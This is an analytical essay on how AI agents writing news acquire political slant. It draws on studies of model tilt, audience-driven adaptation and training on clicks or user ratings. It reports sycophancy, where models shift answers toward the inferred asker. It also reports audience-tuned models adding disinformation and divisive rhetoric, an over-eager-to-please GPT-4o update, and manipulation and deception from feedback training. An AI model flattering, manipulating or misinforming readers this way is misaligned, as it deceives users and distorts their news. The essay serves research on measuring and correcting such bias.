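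Unlike a journalist, a model earns no wage, so Baron's bargain does not apply. The operator pays the developer, whose reasons for giving the model a slant may have nothing to do with news. The developer may also keep some control over the model after the sale. According to Begeek, the Convovo researchers found hidden instructions added to some of their requests to Grok. A model may therefore receive instructions other than those in the operator's charter.

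An operator can replace a model in a day, while replacing a newsroom's staff takes years. A model's slant is therefore easier to remove, but also easier to introduce by accident, because a routine upgrade changes the model behind every article at once. Economists can follow a journalist's byline for a decade, but researchers may lose access to a model within months, so they should save its articles while it is still running.

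The most important difference for readers is that one model can write for many outlets at once, so a new outlet may not bring new habits the way a new reporter usually does. Outlets that share a model can still differ because of their charters. In the example above, two outlets that both use model A can be 0.20 apart for this reason, while two outlets with the same charter but different models are at most 0.06 apart.

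### How alike different models are

If different models had the same tilt, even a market with many developers would offer little variety. Some evidence suggests that models do tilt alike. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that all six models tested, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, leaned left on three questionnaires. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences among news sources ranked the sources similarly, perhaps because they learned from much of the same web text. Elle's seven reward models also ranked demographic groups in a similar order.

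Yet models with similar rankings can differ in how much they slant. Two models could agree on which of eight policies they support most and least, even if one is further left on all eight. The six models' average scores on the Political Compass Test ranged from −1.23 to −0.42 on a scale from −2 to +2, so they all leaned in the same direction but by different amounts.

Other evidence shows larger differences. In the Convovo study, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers and agreed with Grok in fewer than 10 percent of races. It chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, while Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. The models had to give a single name without hedging, which can turn a slight preference into a nearly unanimous result. OpenAI also objects that the test does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The results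 therefore exaggerate the gap that would appear between the models in news writing, but they make it unlikely that all models lean the same way.

Models with the same pretraining can still differ in which sources they prefer. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on Llama 3.1 8B, one with Meta's post-training and one trained further on output from DeepSeek-R1, and found that their source preferences differed markedly. An operator may therefore change an outlet's slant more than expected by switching between models in the same family, and less than expected by switching developers.

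The effect on a whole market depends on both the average tilt of the available models and their differences. Let $c$ be the average tilt, $\tau$ the standard deviation of tilt across models, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of what each outlet adds through its own charter, sources and editors. If $n$ outlets divide themselves equally among $K$ models picked at random, the average slant of the outlets varies around $c$ with variance

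$$\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding outlets reduces only the second term, while adding models reduces the first. Neither changes $c$.

*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) gives a rough idea of how much models lean. On polarized political issues, 41 models had an average score of 0.23 (positive means left), with a standard deviation of 0.35. Twelve were slightly right of center and none was strongly right-leaning. The scores come from chatbots' answers rather than news, and the models are now old. But if news followed the same pattern, the models' contribution to the average slant of 45 outlets would have a standard deviation of 0.35 with one model shared by all the outlets, and about 0.18 with four. The average leftward tilt of 0.23 would remain either way unless operators wrote charters to offset it.

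## Testing whether slant follows the audience

An operator can write a charter to offset a model's tilt, but can also write one to please readers. In that case slant will follow the audience, even among outlets that use the same model. The evidence on this comes from chatbots' answers, rewritten newspaper articles and models trained on simulated readers, not from working agent newsrooms.

### How readers' preferences reach an agent

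An audience can influence slant most directly through the charter. Merket told Kahn that his editorial responsibility begins with choosing the system's priorities. An operator can choose those priorities to suit a market, and Daily News editors have a financial reason to do so. According to Columbia Journalism Review, an editor pays the company at least $299 a month and, once subscriptions cover that fee, gives it half of any further revenue. An editor in a conservative town who asks for more stories about property taxes may only be trying to keep subscribers.

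To personalize news, the software gives the model information about one reader, and the model writes a version for that person. Readers do not have to state their politics for a model to infer them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models guessed participants' political views from their past conversations, and participants tended to rate the guesses as somewhat or very accurate.

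An outlet can also tune its agents automatically on clicks or subscriptions. The software tries several headlines, records which one people open, and makes similar headlines more likely. The instructions need not mention politics. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a system that lets a publisher set the degree and type of engagement in a rewritten headline.

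The last route is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is addressing. In an agent newsroom that person is usually the operator, whose software writes the prompts. A charter full of conservative vocabulary could therefore shift the articles' slant even if it gave no political instructions. Readers' tips and comments could have the same effect if the agents read them.

### How far models adapt to the person asking

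In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel measured sycophancy by changing only who seemed to be asking. They gave six models the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93 percent.

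The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left on the researchers' main measure, which compares whole distributions of answers. In the simpler percentages above, the ratio is closer to three. This difference between right and left may arise partly because answers that already lean left have little room to move further left.

Törnberg and Schimmel propose another explanation, that a model told nothing about its audience may assume one. They asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a declared progressive. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused it. But if the explanation is right, an operator can't remove the audience's influence by leaving it out of the prompt.

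Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put a short biography of the user before each question, using 2,700 combinations of ideology, race, gender, age and education. They found shifts in both directions. Stated ideology had the largest effect, and every model with enough usable answers moved toward the user's side. Across the ten models, stances also differed by 1.14 points on a five-point scale between prompts built on one side's assumptions and prompts built on the other's. Swapping only the contested terms produced a gap of 0.74 points.

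These experiments asked models for opinions, which allow more freedom than a news article does. Minici and colleagues' audit of search assistants found that describing the user as left- or right-wing did not significantly change which outlets appeared. An agent may therefore adapt its wording to readers more than it adapts its choice of sources, though the two kinds of experiment used different models and tasks.

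### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, learn from an audience's choices. In the task closest to news, a model read a news article and wrote competing social media posts about it. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers with different personas, each of whom commented on the posts and chose one. The researchers trained the model on the posts that most readers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. Two other tasks used the same procedure for campaign messages and sales pitches.

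The second version usually won more readers. Against its untrained self, Qwen won 57.5 percent of the contests over news posts and Llama won 52.4 percent. GPT-4o then checked the texts for false claims and populist rhetoric:

| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in news posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
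| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |

The paper's summary highlights a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media. That figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose by about three percentage points, while Llama's rate fell. The results for campaign messages are more consistent, since both problems increased in both models.

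Individual changes were sometimes small. One source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. In a campaign message, the untrained model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained model described the candidate as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it.

El and Zou's experiment shows that audience feedback can change the accuracy and rhetoric of a text. It does not show that the text moves toward the audience's side, because they neither measured slant nor varied the audience's politics. More populism need not mean more slant on average if candidates on both sides adopt it. Training one copy of the model on conservative personas and another on liberal ones would test whether slant follows the audience.

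The readers were also simulated. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56 percent of 925 comparisons, but the researchers did not test the news posts on real people. Models can misjudge political readers in particular. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that models overestimated how well their own rewording of partisan news would work.

Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, measured something close to slant in full news articles. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 13,508 New York Times articles from 1 to 10 for how engaging and how politically divisive they were. They treat the divisiveness rating as a measure of leftward slant because the newspaper's articles range from neutral to left-leaning. Among articles on similar topics, each extra point of engagement was associated with about one extra point of divisiveness.

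The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B to rewrite the articles to be more engaging. On 983 articles held out of training, Gemini's ratings rose by 2.57 points for engagement and 1.75 points for divisiveness. One article described how senators had less access to COVID-19 tests than the White House did, and the rewrite added phrases such as "chilling message" and "self-serving".

An outlet that tunes for engagement could thus drift further in the direction it already leans without anyone intending it. But the training examples of engaging writing came from GPT-4o-mini, not from readers' clicks, so the drift may partly reflect GPT-4o-mini's predictions of what readers like, which is a supply-side cause.

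### Varying only the audience

To find out whether an agent's slant follows its audience, a researcher can keep the model, the events and the source documents fixed and change only the audience. What this means in practice depends on the route:

| Route | What to vary |
|---|---|
| Charter written for a market | The charter's description of the readers |
| Personalization | The reader profile that the software supplies |
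| Tuning on clicks or subscriptions | Whose clicks the agent learns from |
| Agreement with the person addressed | Who appears to have written the prompt |

The test resembles the model-by-charter experiment, but it varies the audience instead of the charter. The prompt should describe the readers without telling the model what to write. For example, it could say "Our readers are mostly Republican" but not "You are a conservative reporter", which would test obedience rather than adaptation to an audience. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) points to a similar distinction between telling a model who the user is ("I am") and telling it who to be ("You are").

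In an invented example, an agent writes about the same events for three areas. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are more conservative.

| Republican share of the area | Average slant score |
|---|---|
| 35% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.47 |
| 65% | 0.50 |

The slope is the change in slant divided by the change in audience:

$$b=\frac{0.50-0.44}{0.65-0.35}=0.2$$

If $r$ is the Republican share, the three scores lie on the line

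$$\text{slant}=0.47+0.2\,(r-0.5).$$

Each additional 10 percentage points of Republicans in the audience moves the articles 0.02 to the right, which suggests that demand drives the slant. A slope of zero would mean that the agent writes the same way for every audience, so any tilt would suggest supply instead.

Both causes can operate together. Suppose human newspapers in evenly divided areas average 0.52 on the same events. The agent's middle edition is 0.05 to the left of them, and catering to a partisan majority cannot explain that gap, because the area has none. The gap probably comes from the model's training, the charter or the source documents. In the most Republican area, the response to readers cancels more than half of this tilt, leaving the edition only 0.02 to the left of the newspapers, so anyone who read only that edition would think the agent had almost no slant.

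The slope combines how much readers' ideal slant varies between areas with how strongly the outlet responds to that variation. Gentzkow and Shapiro's slant equation separates the two. An agent that fully matches small differences in readers' ideal slant can have the same slope as one that only partly matches large differences.

The test needs at least three audiences, because the agent may adapt more to one side than to the other, as happened in Törnberg and Schimmel's survey. If the Democratic, middle and Republican editions scored 0.466, 0.47 and 0.502, the score would have moved eight times as far for Republicans as for Democrats. A researcher with only the outer two editions would calculate a slope of 0.12 and miss this difference. It also helps to include an edition with no description of the audience and one with an irrelevant description, such as "our readers mostly commute by train".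 The irrelevant description should not change the score.

The number of events limits precision. If the difference between the outer two editions has a standard deviation of 0.20 across events, the researcher needs about 90 events to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the average difference of 0.06. With 90 events, the slope of 0.2 has a margin of error of about ±0.14. Narrowing that to ±0.05 requires nearly 700 events.

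A personalized agent's memory can carry information from one run into the next, so each audience needs a fresh copy of the agent. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) took a similar precaution with ChatGPT, using three new accounts and keeping the two politically different personas that used the memory feature on separate ones.

### Why published stories are not enough

An archive from an outlet with one audience cannot show whether slant follows the audience, because the audience never varies. If the outlet serves the 65 percent Republican area and scores 0.50, the agent may be adapting to its readers, or it may score 0.50 for any audience. More articles from the same outlet will not help, because the archive would look the same in either case.

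An archive with many editions covers different audiences, but too many other things vary along with the audience. Republican and Democratic towns have different news, different officials to quote and often different editors. The news may also have partly shaped its readers' politics, as with Fox News and its viewers.

Comparing only the 11 Daily News papers that have no local editor removes the influence of editors, but not that of local sources. A Republican council's vocabulary could enter the articles through meeting transcripts even if the agent had no information about the town's readers.

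Rerunning the agent would separate the audience's influence from that of the towns' events and sources. The researcher would save each town's documents and have the agent write from every set for every town's audience. If the slope were 0.5 for the published papers and 0.2 for the reruns, the remaining 0.3 would come from differences in events and sources. With only 11 towns, the slope for the published papers would be imprecise, but the reruns could use hundreds of events.

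To test whether the clicks an agent learns from affect its slant, the operator can make several copies of the agent and randomly assign each to learn from readers in either Republican or Democratic areas. Both groups of readers should see the same stories. After a month, all the copies write from the same saved documents. A consistent difference between the two sets must come from whose clicks they learned from. Describing an audience in the prompt cannot reveal what the agent has already learned from clicks.

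Researchers can test a separate question, whether readers want the slant at all, by randomly assigning them versions of an article. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with chatbot answers in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on controversial issues, then showed each participant a randomly chosen answer on each of four issues. Some answers argued for one side, and others gave each side a short paragraph.

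On average, approval was less than 10 percent lower for the balanced answers than for answers that took the participant's own side. The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5 percent. This suggests that demand for slant is fairly weak, at least in answers to political questions. However, people may not pay for a subscription to news they approve of, and they may click on things they do not approve of.

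If an agent has a steep slope but its readers do not reward slant, the agent is catering to a stereotype of them. An operator could then reduce the slant without losing many readers.

### When user ratings become part of the model

The audience test can misclassify slant that came from an earlier audience. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time, with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model became noticeably more eager to please. The company thinks the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Tests with a small number of users had looked good before the launch because those users liked the model, so audience approval is a poor safeguard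 against sycophancy.

OpenAI does not report whether the update affected political slant, but training on ratings could affect it. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans approve of a left-leaning phrase, and the figures are reversed for a right-leaning one. If 70 percent of raters are Democrats and the rest are Republicans, the left-leaning phrase gets $0.7\times60+0.3\times40=54$ percent approval and the right-leaning one gets 46 percent, so training on these ratings favors the left-leaning phrase.

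The model may then use that phrase for every audience. The test would show a slope of zero, and a researcher would attribute the tilt to supply. That is correct for the operator, because the tilt comes from the model. But the tilt began as demand from chatbot users, most of whom have probably never read the outlet.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how ratings can also make a model more responsive to its audience. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and post-training then makes the model agree more with whoever is asking. The same ratings could therefore shift the line in the example up or down, make it steeper, or both.

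The agreement may start before models are trained on ratings, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked small open models through the stages of their training. One of them already sided with the user's stated position on 96.8 percent of political questions after mid-training, a late part of pretraining that comes before any training on preferences. A neutral model would have sided with the user 50 percent of the time.

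### What developers could release

The most useful data would be two versions of a model that differ only in whether post-training included user ratings. Running the audience test on both might give these invented results:

| Version | Score for an evenly divided audience | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Without user ratings | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| With user ratings | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Here the ratings account for 0.02 of the 0.05 leftward tilt relative to human newspapers, and for three-quarters of the slope. Comparing two public releases would be less informative because other things can change between them. OpenAI's April update, for example, also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company suspects that several of the changes contributed.

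Developers could also release anonymized ratings labeled with each rater's politics. Most companies probably do not collect this information, but they could ask a sample of volunteers, as Stray and colleagues asked their participants. A researcher could then retrain the model with each party's ratings weighted equally. In the example with the two phrases, both would get 50 percent approval, so the ratings would favor neither. If the retrained model still tilted as much, the mix of raters would not be the cause.

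A published sycophancy score cannot replace these data. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) examines the manipulative behavior that training on user feedback can produce, yet the models trained this way scored about the same as before on standard sycophancy tests.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If a tilt is the same for every audience, an operator can reduce it by changing the model, the charter or the sources. Hiding readers' politics from the agent will not help, because the agent is not using that information. If the tilt comes from old user ratings, the developer can rebalance those ratings, but an operator who rents the model can only write instructions against the tilt or switch to another model.

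If slant comes from personalization, the operator can remove political information from reader profiles or publish one version of each story for everyone. Readers can still get news about their own town. Replacing the model is less reliable, since the new one may adapt to readers just as much.

When the cause is tuning on clicks, a new model will start to drift as soon as the tuning resumes, so the operator has to change what the tuning rewards. Cheng and colleagues trained a second version of their model to weight engagement and limiting divisiveness equally. It kept 83 percent of the gain in engagement with less than half of the increase in divisiveness. When they started from a model already trained to write less divisively, the articles became 0.78 points less divisive than the originals and stayed about as engaging.

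None of these changes will stop an operator who deliberately writes a partisan charter because it sells. The agent is then doing what its operator wants, and outsiders can at most ask for a public charter, like Redazione Zero's, where readers can see which audience the outlet is written for.
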